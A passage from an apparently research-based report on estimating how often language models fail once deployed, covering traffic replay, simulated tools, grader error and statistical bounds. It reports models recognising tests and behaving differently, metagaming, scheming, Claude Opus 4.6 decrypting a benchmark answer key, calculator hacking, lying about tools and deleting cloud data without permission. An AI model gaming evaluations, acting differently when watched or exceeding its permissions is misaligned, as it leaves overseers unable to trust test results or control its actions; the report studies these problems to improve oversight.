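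This is the best available evidence on the assumption that inputs don't change with the model. The assumption was not exactly true, but it caused less error than the imperfect simulation did. In the invented example of users adapting to a new model, the true rate was 2.9 times the forecast, slightly more than the worst case here.

The result may not hold for every release. GPT-5.4 was a modest update to a chatbot that people already used, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities. They measured outcomes from seven to 21 days after release, so they would have missed slower adaptation. An unrealistic simulation can also hide the effect of new inputs. For example, if it prevents most calculator hacking, it can't show how much more of it the new inputs would cause.

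The first bracket covers every change in the inputs, whether or not the new model caused it. For a typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions for a model) during these periods, so changes in what users asked cannot explain all the variation. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic would have worked better.

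The method also keeps the old model's earlier replies in each conversation. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The traffic left out

The prefixes were a random sample of only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, as well as traffic from Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies' software uses the models) and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons.

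In a causal graph, these exclusions are arrows into S from the user's privacy settings, the product and the presence of a file. All three could be related to failure. People who plan to misuse a model have a reason to opt out or use a Temporary Chat, and a model may make different mistakes with a long document than with a short question. The sample contains none of the excluded inputs, so a larger sample drawn the same way would not show how often the model fails on them.

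The check after release cannot reveal the resulting bias because it excludes the same traffic. Suppose the excluded traffic is half of the total. The included half has the running example's original mix of inputs and produces 49 failures per 100,000. The excluded half has the mix used in the user adaptation example, which contains more attacks, and produces 140 per 100,000. The simulation's forecast and the check's result would both be 49, but the rate over all traffic would be about 95.

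The accuracy figures therefore apply to ChatGPT conversations that have no attachments and come from people who share their data. They do not measure how often GPT-5.4 fails for business customers or across all of OpenAI's products. A finding that one model fails less often than another also applies more broadly only if the same model fails less often in the excluded traffic. Calculator hacking is still a real failure of these models, regardless of which traffic the researchers excluded.

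### Finding new kinds of failure

A developer can also search simulated responses for failures that nobody has thought to track. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of this kind would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. The result is weak evidence that the search would catch other failures, because calculator hacking was relatively common and the researchers ran the test after it had been discovered.

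A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses also found no new kinds of failure. This result is meant to rule out new kinds of failure above a calculated detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one response in 35,000. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds of failure, the chance that any kind above the threshold appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the search always catches a failure that appears at least ten times.

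OpenAI says it can estimate failure rates before release down to about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in deployment. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and judge whether each was real traffic or an evaluation. OpenAI reports that it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional evaluations, which included coding, maths and misbehaviour tests, the rate was 98.9% to 100%. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

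The researchers also looked for awareness of being tested in GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of samples from real traffic and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the tests of misbehaviour. Metagaming, or reasoning about how others will grade or monitor the model, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of samples from the traditional evaluations. The simulation's rates were within 2.6 times those for real traffic on all three measures.

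Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 2.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A mix of models produced the original traffic, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation. Metagaming rates were almost identical in simulated and real traffic.

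### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, because it may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4. The simulator had access to the original conversation and past tool responses, could run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and had read-only access to network services.

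GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated versions of the same step and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, while also improving the judge, so the simulator might fool other judges less often. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated version of GPT-6 Astra's work 42.6% of the time.

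Realistic steps don't guarantee accurate failure rates, but there is some direct evidence on rates. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding traffic with GPT-5.4 itself produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. Monitoring of staff use then found increases of similar size. Some of the prefixes came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made this forecast easier than one based only on the old model's traffic.

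For the next release, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 staff tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use by its own staff, who may give the model different work from other users.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

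Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either, which the graders use to detect deception. Without the chain of thought, the average error for misbehaviour other than disallowed content rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In theory, WildChat should work only if its users' prompts are as likely to cause failures as those of today's ChatGPT users. The averages suggest that this is roughly true for ordinary chat, but some individual errors are large. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little that resembles agents' work. About 67%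 of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

A public data set also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly the same (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

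### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release.

Such changes can have a large effect. In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference between the two models in that category. So most of the sixfold drop probably came from changes in measurement rather than a safer model.

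OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, so that errors common to both cancel out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. These were the only changes in disallowed content that were statistically significant at the 10% level, with no correction for testing several categories. At that level, testing 20 categories could produce about two false alarms.

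The GPT-5.6 card also reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real failure rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. Both figures come from replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic, so they measure how realistic the test setup is but leave out any error from changing inputs. To fully check the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI would have to grade real GPT-5.6 traffic with the same software and instructions it used before release.

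## When behaviour or scoring in the test differs from deployment

Every formula so far for recovering the deployment failure rate assumes that an input would have the same outcome in a test as in deployment. Write p₁(m, h) for the probability that a grader records a failure when model m receives input h in a test, and p₀(m, h) for the probability that m really fails on h in deployment. Even a developer who knows the exact share D(h) of every input in traffic can only calculate Σ D(h) × p₁(m, h), which is wrong by

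Σ D(h) × [p₁(m, h) − p₀(m, h)].

Reweighting cannot fix this, because it only changes how much each input counts, and the inputs are already weighted correctly. In a causal graph, the violation is an arrow from S to Y, because being in the evaluation set itself affects the outcome. As with failures used for training, no recorded feature can block that arrow, so Theorem 2 does not apply.

Suppose the model in the running example fails on 20% of attacks by users but on only 2% of the same attacks in a test. With perfect weights, the developer would estimate 31 failures per 100,000 when the true rate is 49. A model that failed on 2% of attacks everywhere would give the same test results, so more tests of this kind could not reveal the true rate.

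The assumption can fail when the model recognises the test, the product differs from the system the developer tested, or the grader makes mistakes.

### How well models detect tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark of models' ability to tell evaluation from deployment. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

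Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. They asked each model directly, using the questions that got its best performance, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. They did not measure whether models act on what they detect.

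They also found that all the models they tested as judges tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like deployment than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. This clue affects outsiders who replay public conversations. By contrast, GPT-5.2 judged OpenAI's replays of its own traffic to be almost as real as the original conversations.

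A model can detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained linear probes on the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, the probe at the best layer distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs, and the probe scores barely correlated with the judge's. A developer who only searches a model's reasoning for phrases like "this is a test" could therefore miss most cases.

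### Whether detection changes behaviour

A short derivation separates the ability to detect tests from its effect on the failure rate. For one kind of input, suppose the model fails with probability s when it takes a conversation for a test and u when it takes it for real. It recognises a share a of tests and mistakes a share b of real conversations for tests. Then

deployment failure rate − test failure rate = (a − b) × (u − s).

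The first factor measures how well the model tells tests from deployment, and the second measures how much its behaviour changes when it suspects a test. If either is zero, there is no bias. For example, a model might recognise 80% of tests and mistake 20% of real conversations for tests. If it fails on 5% of attacks when it suspects a test and 25% otherwise, it will fail on 9% of attacks in the test and 21% in deployment.

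The formula also limits how far recognition can lower the test failure rate. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. At the 26% rate, even if the model never failed when it recognised a test, its deployment failure rate would be only about a third higher than its test rate. For the test to understate the deployment rate tenfold, the model would have to recognise about 90% of test prompts. These calculations assume that recognition is unrelated to which inputs the model would fail on. A model that recognised exactly the prompts it would otherwise fail on could show no failures in the test while recognising few prompts overall.

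Evidence on the second factor is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often models complied with requests in different contexts and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Heidari and colleagues review one study in which stating that a conversation was a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved, and another in which it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

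The most informative experiments change whether a model appears to believe it is being tested, while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, edited a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that removing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* calls the effect clear but incomplete, perhaps because removing the visible reasoning leaves other signs of recognition in place. The same talk describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. Both experiments suggest that tests can understate failure rates, although suppressing a feature may also change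 behaviour for other reasons.

No single correction would work for all models or tests. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that changing a model's awareness of being tested shifted its behaviour in different directions depending on the model and the task. Behaviour can also vary with the kind of test a model suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its capabilities than when it described a test of its safety.

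A model that recognises a test can also misbehave in ways it would not in deployment. On BrowseComp, a test of web research with 1,266 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key, and it made 16 further attempts. Ordinary research requests have no answer key to steal, so counting these cases would overstate the rate of this kind of failure in deployment.

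Removing a model's statements about testing does not necessarily remove the bias. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to Python code more often in tests than in deployment. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, a gap of 7.0 percentage points remained in one model and 65.3 in another. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* had more success with a similar model by altering its internal activity directly, which made it act as if deployed even when a test cue was present. This approach could help developers estimate u from test prompts, but researchers had deliberately trained the model to respond to test cues, so the result may not carry over to models that learned such behaviour on their own.

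### Comparing test-like and realistic prompts

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving a model the same task in test-like and deployment-like contexts and reporting the difference, which they call the Evaluation Differential. They prove that an average over both contexts cannot reveal this difference. A model that always behaves safely in test-like contexts and never does in deployment-like ones averages 50%, the same as a model that behaves safely half the time in both. In another of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit for deployment is 10%. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in deployment, the model passes the evaluation but schemes 25% of the time once deployed.

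Some differences between testing and deployment are easy to correct. The UK AI Security Institute measured a 24-point difference in sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, between inputs phrased as questions and inputs phrased other ways. Both kinds of input occur in deployment, so a developer can weight the results for each by how common it is there. Weighting cannot correct for a cue that occurs in every test and never in deployment, so the developer must create artificial contexts that resemble deployment. If the model still distinguishes these contexts from real use, the measured difference between its test and deployment behaviour will be too small.

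*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* compared 371 role-playing prompts with more natural versions. A language model wrote seven rewrites of each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a probe scored as most like deployment, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. Six models answered both versions, and a panel of judge models classified each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal. On average, rewriting reduced the share of deceptive answers by about 25 percentage points and increased the shares of honest answers and refusals by about 13 points each. The drop in deception ranged from 3 points for GPT-OSS 20B to 39 for Llama 3.3 70B.

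Taken at face value, these results suggest that the models behaved worse in tests than they would in deployment. However, rewriting the prompts may have changed the task as well as its realism. In one published example, the model originally had to play an employee who is spreading rumours about a co-worker and respond to a colleague's question. In the rewrite, the user asks for advice on what to tell the colleague. A model could answer the first prompt deceptively because it is playing a role, but refuse to help with the second. The researchers checked by hand that every rewrite kept the original intent, but a rewrite can do that and still change what the model is asked to do.

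The probe's results also suggest that something besides recognition contributed to the fall in deception. The share of prompts it classed as deployment-like rose by only 12 percentage points, so more than half of the fall must have come from prompts that stayed in the same class. But the probe's scores rose across the whole set, so greater realism could still explain part of the effect.

### What black-box testing cannot rule out

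A black-box evaluation uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave differently when an input contains a trigger that is rare in tests but common in deployment. Suppose Model A never fails, while Model B fails whenever a prompt contains a certain type of error log, and only then. These logs appear in one in 10,000 test prompts and one in 100 deployment inputs. An evaluation with 1,000 random test prompts has about a 90% chance of including no such log, and without one it can't distinguish the two models. In deployment, Model B would fail on about 1,000 of every 100,000 inputs.

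Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error in such cases. Let ε be the share of test prompts with the trigger, δ the share of deployment inputs with it, L the difference in failure rate between inputs with and without it, and m the number of tests. For at least one of the two models, any method of estimating the deployment failure rate has an expected error of at least

(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

In the example, this is about 226 failures per 100,000. The theorem assumes that the models behave identically on all inputs without the trigger, and that the evaluator has no access to deployment traffic.

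A developer can often avoid the second assumption by drawing the 1,000 inputs from traffic. They will then almost certainly include some error logs, which makes the bound negligible. Replaying traffic does not help if the replayed inputs lack the trigger, as when the trigger is a date after the release. Because of this lack of overlap, described earlier, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL ÷ 4 however many tests the developer runs.

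Choosing each test based on earlier responses may not help either. If the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, every new prompt has the same chance ε of containing one, whatever the search strategy. Srivastava also describes a cryptographic trigger that appears in every deployment input but that no tester could feasibly find. Srivastava says these two worst cases do not show how typical trained models behave. Real triggers may follow patterns that a search can exploit.

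Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives an upper bound on the difference between test and deployment. Let I be the mutual information between everything the model sees and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the first reveals about the second. If tests and deployment are equally likely, and a given response counts as equally bad in both, the failure rates differ by at most

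√(2I),

with I measured using natural logarithms. If nothing the model sees reveals the test, I is zero and the rates are equal.

The bound is too loose to guarantee a low failure rate. Suppose the model's only clue about whether it is being tested is a signal that is right 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02, and the bound allows the test and deployment failure rates to differ by 20 percentage points, about 400 times the failure rate in the running example. A large I does not show that the rates differ, because the model may ignore the clue.

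Developers also cannot calculate I for real conversations. Santos-Grueiro uses probes as a substitute and trains models to make the context harder for a probe to detect. One experiment used a Qwen model that agreed with a false claim when the user seemed to be a flat-earther. During training, the probe stopped being able to distinguish the two kinds of user well before the model stopped agreeing. A probe's failure to distinguish two contexts is therefore weak evidence that a model treats them alike.

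### When the product differs from the tested system

A product usually adds instructions, tools, memory and safeguards to a model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing the model alone cannot show how the product behaves. It describes two medical products built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other requires the model to ask about a patient's history, medications and allergies before making a recommendation. A test of the shared model would give the same result for both products, even though they behave differently.

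The argument is correct for a model tested alone, but it does not rule out estimating the failure rate of a known product. A developer can treat the system's configuration c as a separating feature, which gives

R(m) = Σ share of traffic with configuration c × failure rate of m in configuration c.

For example, suppose 70% of a model's traffic comes through the developer's own app, where it fails on 49 of every 100,000 inputs. The other 30% comes through customers' software, where it fails on 200 of every 100,000. The overall rate is about 94 per 100,000, so a developer who tested only the app would underestimate it by nearly a factor of two. Testing the model in both settings and weighting the results by traffic would give the correct rate.

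This requires overlap between tested and deployed configurations, which is hard to achieve when customers write their own instructions or connect their own tools. Memory makes it harder, because stored information about each user can affect the system's responses. The developer must also decide whether to count every bad response from the model as a failure or only those that reach the user, since a filter or human reviewer may stop some of them.

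An adjustment measured on an older model may not work for a new one. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models four sets of instructions. Telling the models to help users check the answer raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The experiment was small and did not measure safety failures, but it shows why a developer should test the new model in the full product. Differences between the test software and the real product caused most of OpenAI's largest forecasting error, which was for calculator hacking.

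### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves unflagged. If R is the true failure rate, the share of responses that it flags is

sensitivity × R + (1 − specificity) × (1 − R).

Suppose the true failure rate is 49 per 100,000 and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, meaning it wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable responses. In every 100,000 responses, it correctly flags about 44 and wrongly flags about 100, for a total of 144. About 69% of the flags are false.

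The same grader would seem very accurate on the running example's evaluation set, where 8.4% of responses are failures and only about 1% of its flags would be false. Reweighting those results to match traffic would give a total of 144 per 100,000, which is wrong because most of the weight moves to ordinary inputs, where false alarms far outnumber real failures.

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can reverse the formula:

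R = [share flagged − (1 − specificity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the correction gives (0.00144 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or about 49 per 100,000. Srivastava uses the same correction for a probe that detects triggers inside a model.

The correction fails if the grader's error rates in traffic differ from those in the test. For example, real conversations may be longer than test prompts or in languages that the grader handles poorly. The table shows what happens if the developer assumes a specificity of 99.9%. The true rate is still 49, and sensitivity is still 90%.

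| Actual specificity in traffic | Flagged per 100,000 | Corrected estimate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.95% | 94 | −7 |
| 99.9% | 144 | 49 |
| 99.8% | 244 | 160 |

Overstating specificity by 0.1 percentage points more than triples the estimate, and understating it by 0.05 points makes the estimate negative. To estimate specificity with a standard error of 10 per 100,000, experts would have to check about 100,000 acceptable responses. If they graded 100,000 random responses instead, they could estimate the failure rate directly, with a standard error of about 7 per 100,000.

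Checking only the flagged responses takes much less expert time. In the example, experts would review 144 responses per 100,000, find the 44 real failures, and divide by the sensitivity of 90% to estimate 49 failures in total. They would no longer need the specificity, but they would still need the sensitivity, which is difficult to measure in traffic because only about one in 20,000 unflagged responses is a failure. A failure-filtered set contains many more failures, but the grader may detect them more or less often than typical ones.

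Comparing forecasts with later results, as OpenAI did, may not expose a grader's errors. If the same grader wrongly flagged one in 1,000 acceptable responses before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate even though both were far above the true failure rate.

### Calibrating a judge

Many evaluations use a score from a judge model instead of a yes-or-no label. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrate such scores using a small sample with trusted labels. They predict the trusted label from the judge's score by fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises. The prediction can also use features such as answer length.

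The main addition is a check on whether the calibration still works in a new setting. For each new model, time period or group of users, the evaluator collects a few more trusted labels and tests whether the average difference between the label and the prediction is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator must recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores. Ranking two models is less demanding, because an error that affects both equally does not change their order.

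Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five systems, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. GPT-5 provided the trusted labels. In 50 runs, the usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The calibrated scores also put 94% of pairs of systems in the right order on average. For a deliberately unhelpful system, the check showed that calibration overestimated the average score by 0.31. These results measure agreement with GPT-5, so they do not show that the calibrated scores would match human judgements.

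The check is much less useful for rare failures. Labelling 5% of the responses to those prompts would give about 248 trusted labels. At a failure rate of 49 per 100,000, there is only an 11% chance that they would include even one failure, so the developer would usually learn nothing from the check about failures that the judge misses. The labels must also come from the setting the developer cares about. Before release, the closest available sample is the new model's responses to replayed traffic, and experts would have to read tens of thousands of these responses to find more than a few failures.

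## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the rate is not identifiable

When data and assumptions cannot determine the deployment failure rate, they may still confine it to a range. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends first finding the range under weak assumptions, then checking how much each stronger assumption narrows it. Stronger assumptions also make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

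### Worst-case bounds

Divide deployment traffic into a covered part, where the developer knows the failure rate, and an uncovered part, where it has no results. If u is the uncovered share, then

R = (1 − u) × R(covered) + u × R(uncovered).

The failure rate on uncovered traffic can be anything from 0 to 100%, so R must lie between (1 − u) × R(covered) and (1 − u) × R(covered) + u. The width of this interval is u, the uncovered share of traffic.

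Suppose the evaluation in the running example covers 98% of traffic, where the failure rate is the 49 per 100,000 recovered earlier, and the other 2% is conversations with file attachments. The overall rate is then between 48 and 2,048 per 100,000. This interval is two percentage points wide, about 40 times the recovered rate, and testing more prompts without attachments would not narrow it. If the developer excluded half its traffic, as in the earlier replay example, the interval would run from 24 per 100,000 to just over 50%.

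Election polls have the same problem. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a US poll in which callers tried more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, and the pollsters reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. With no assumptions about the 98.6% who did not respond, Trump's share could be anything from 0.7% to 99.4%. The paper's "total margin of error", which covers error from nonresponse as well as from chance, is about 49 points.

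The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar calculation in 1954 but, as Manski recounts, later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. For rare failures, he was mostly right about the upper end of the interval. If the developer's release limit is 100 failures per 100,000, the worst-case upper bound falls below it only when the uncovered share is under about 0.05%, or one input in 2,000.

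The bounds are still enough to decide on release when the limit falls outside the interval. If the interval is 48 to 2,048 failures per 100,000, the failure rate is above a limit of 40 and below a limit of 3,000, whatever happens in the uncovered traffic. Without further assumptions, a good score can rarely justify releasing a model under a strict limit, though known failures can justify holding it back.

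### Capping the failure rate on uncovered traffic

The simplest assumption to add is that uncovered inputs fail at most k times as often as covered ones. If u is the uncovered share of traffic, the upper bound becomes R(covered) × (1 − u + ku). With 2% of traffic uncovered, the bound is R(covered) × (0.98 + 0.02k).

| Largest assumed ratio, k | Upper bound per 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 |
| 10 | 58 |
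| 50 | 97 |
| 100 | 145 |
| No cap | 2,048 |

A developer who cannot justify any particular k can instead use sensitivity analysis to calculate the value at which its decision would change. With a limit of 100 per 100,000, the decision changes at k = 53, when 2.6% of uncovered inputs fail. The model in the running example fails on 20% of attacks, so attacks would produce this 53-fold difference if they made up 13% of the uncovered inputs. The developer could check that share by sorting a sample of those inputs by kind, without grading any responses.

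Another kind of assumption is that several groups share the same rate. Manski gives an example with three doctors, whose data put their patients' survival probability at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true probability is the same for all three, it must lie in all three intervals, and therefore between 50% and 60%. A company that randomly assigned users to product versions with different gaps in their logs could combine its intervals in the same way if the model failed equally often in every version.

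### Assuming that test prompts are harder than users' prompts

Developers often choose test prompts because they expect the model to fail on them more often than it does in traffic. If they are right, the test failure rate is an upper bound on the rate in traffic. Economists call this type of assumption monotonicity.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) bounds the share of people infected early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois, New York and Italy had each tested less than 2% of their population, so without assumptions the interval for that share was more than 98 percentage points wide. Most people needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This assumption lowered the upper bounds to between 51% and 65%.

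An evaluation can give a tighter bound because it records the kind of each input. In the earlier case, staff choose tricky borderline prompts, so the model fails on 5% of theirs but 1% of users'. If we assume only that the model fails no more often on untested inputs than on tested ones, the upper bound is the raw score of 10%. If we assume this within each kind of input, the upper bound is the reweighted score of 125 per 100,000, which is 80 times lower and still above the true rate of 49 per 100,000.

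The assumption is least safe for ordinary inputs, because nobody chooses them for their difficulty. In another earlier example, users' ordinary prompts were harder than the developer's, and the reweighted score was 49 although the true rate was 137. A more cautious developer could keep the assumption for borderline prompts and attacks, but allow users' ordinary inputs to fail up to ten times as often as its own. In the example with tricky borderline prompts, the upper bound would then be 98 + 95 + 20 = 213 per 100,000.

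### Hidden features and the value that flips a decision

Sometimes a separating feature exists but nobody has recorded it. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, show how to limit the resulting error in epidemiological studies. The analyst specifies two ratios. The first, a, is how many times higher the risk of the outcome can be at one value of the hidden feature than at another. The second, b, is how many times more common any value of the feature can be among selected cases than among unselected ones, or the reverse. The bounding factor is

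F = ab ÷ (a + b − 1).

Smith and VanderWeele use these factors to compare two groups. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025) derive limits for a single rate in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*. When the tested inputs are a tiny part of traffic, the true rate lies between the test rate divided by F and the test rate multiplied by F, capped at 100%.

Suppose a developer has not recorded which borderline prompts are tricky. In the earlier example, the model fails 11 times as often on tricky prompts as on plain ones (5.5% against 0.5%). Tricky prompts are nine times as common in the test as in traffic (90% against 10%), and plain prompts are nine times as common in traffic as in the test. F is therefore 99 ÷ 19 = 5.2. The test rate of 5% then implies a true rate between 0.96% and 26% on borderline inputs, and an overall rate between 48 and 525 failures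 per 100,000. Also assuming that the developer's prompts are at least as hard as users' lowers the upper bound on the overall rate to 125 per 100,000.

F is at most the smaller of a and b. So if a developer is confident that no hidden feature more than doubles the failure rate within a kind of input, they can be equally confident that the reweighted estimate is within a factor of two of the true failure rate, however unrepresentative the evaluation prompts are.

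The factor F can also be used to find the point at which a release decision would flip. With an estimate of 49 per 100,000 and a limit of 100 per 100,000, the decision can change once F exceeds 2.05. If a and b are equal, F reaches this value when both are about 3.5. A hidden feature could therefore flip the decision if it makes inputs about 3.5 times as likely to fail and is about 3.5 times as common in traffic as in the test.

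Smith and VanderWeele's main example is much more robust. A study in Brazil found that the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, were 73 times as high for babies whose mothers had Zika infections in pregnancy. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. This selection could explain the whole association only if the two ratios were each 16.6 in both the infected and uninfected groups, which Smith and VanderWeele consider implausible. A ratio of 3.5 is much more plausible for a language model, since failure rates in the running example differ by a factor of 2,000 between ordinary inputs and attacks.

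This method does not work for sets filtered by the tested model's own failures, because no feature can separate failure from selection there. The analyst has to bound the selection probabilities instead. In the earlier example of staff reporting bad answers, if they report between one in twenty and one in two failures, the rate is between 80 and 800 per 100,000. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) narrows bounds of this type by assuming, for example, that the outcomes are symmetrically distributed, which helps with exam scores but not with yes-or-no failures.

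### Uncertainty about the grader

The grader's error rates may also be known only within a range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that bounds on sensitivity and specificity imply bounds on the outcome's rate. It does not assume that different models make independent errors, since models share training data and methods. Agreement among several judge models is therefore no substitute for measuring their error rates against trusted labels.

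If a grader flags 144 of every 100,000 responses, catches 90% of real failures, and has a specificity between 99.9% and 100%, the true failure rate is between 49 and 160 per 100,000. Any uncertainty about uncovered traffic widens this interval further. In Manski and Molinari's formula for the width of the interval, the contributions from inaccurate tests and from untested people are added together. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends Smith and VanderWeele's approach to studies with both selection bias and misclassified outcomes.

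### Why a very large sample may not help

A developer might hope that millions of test inputs would make up for imperfect selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

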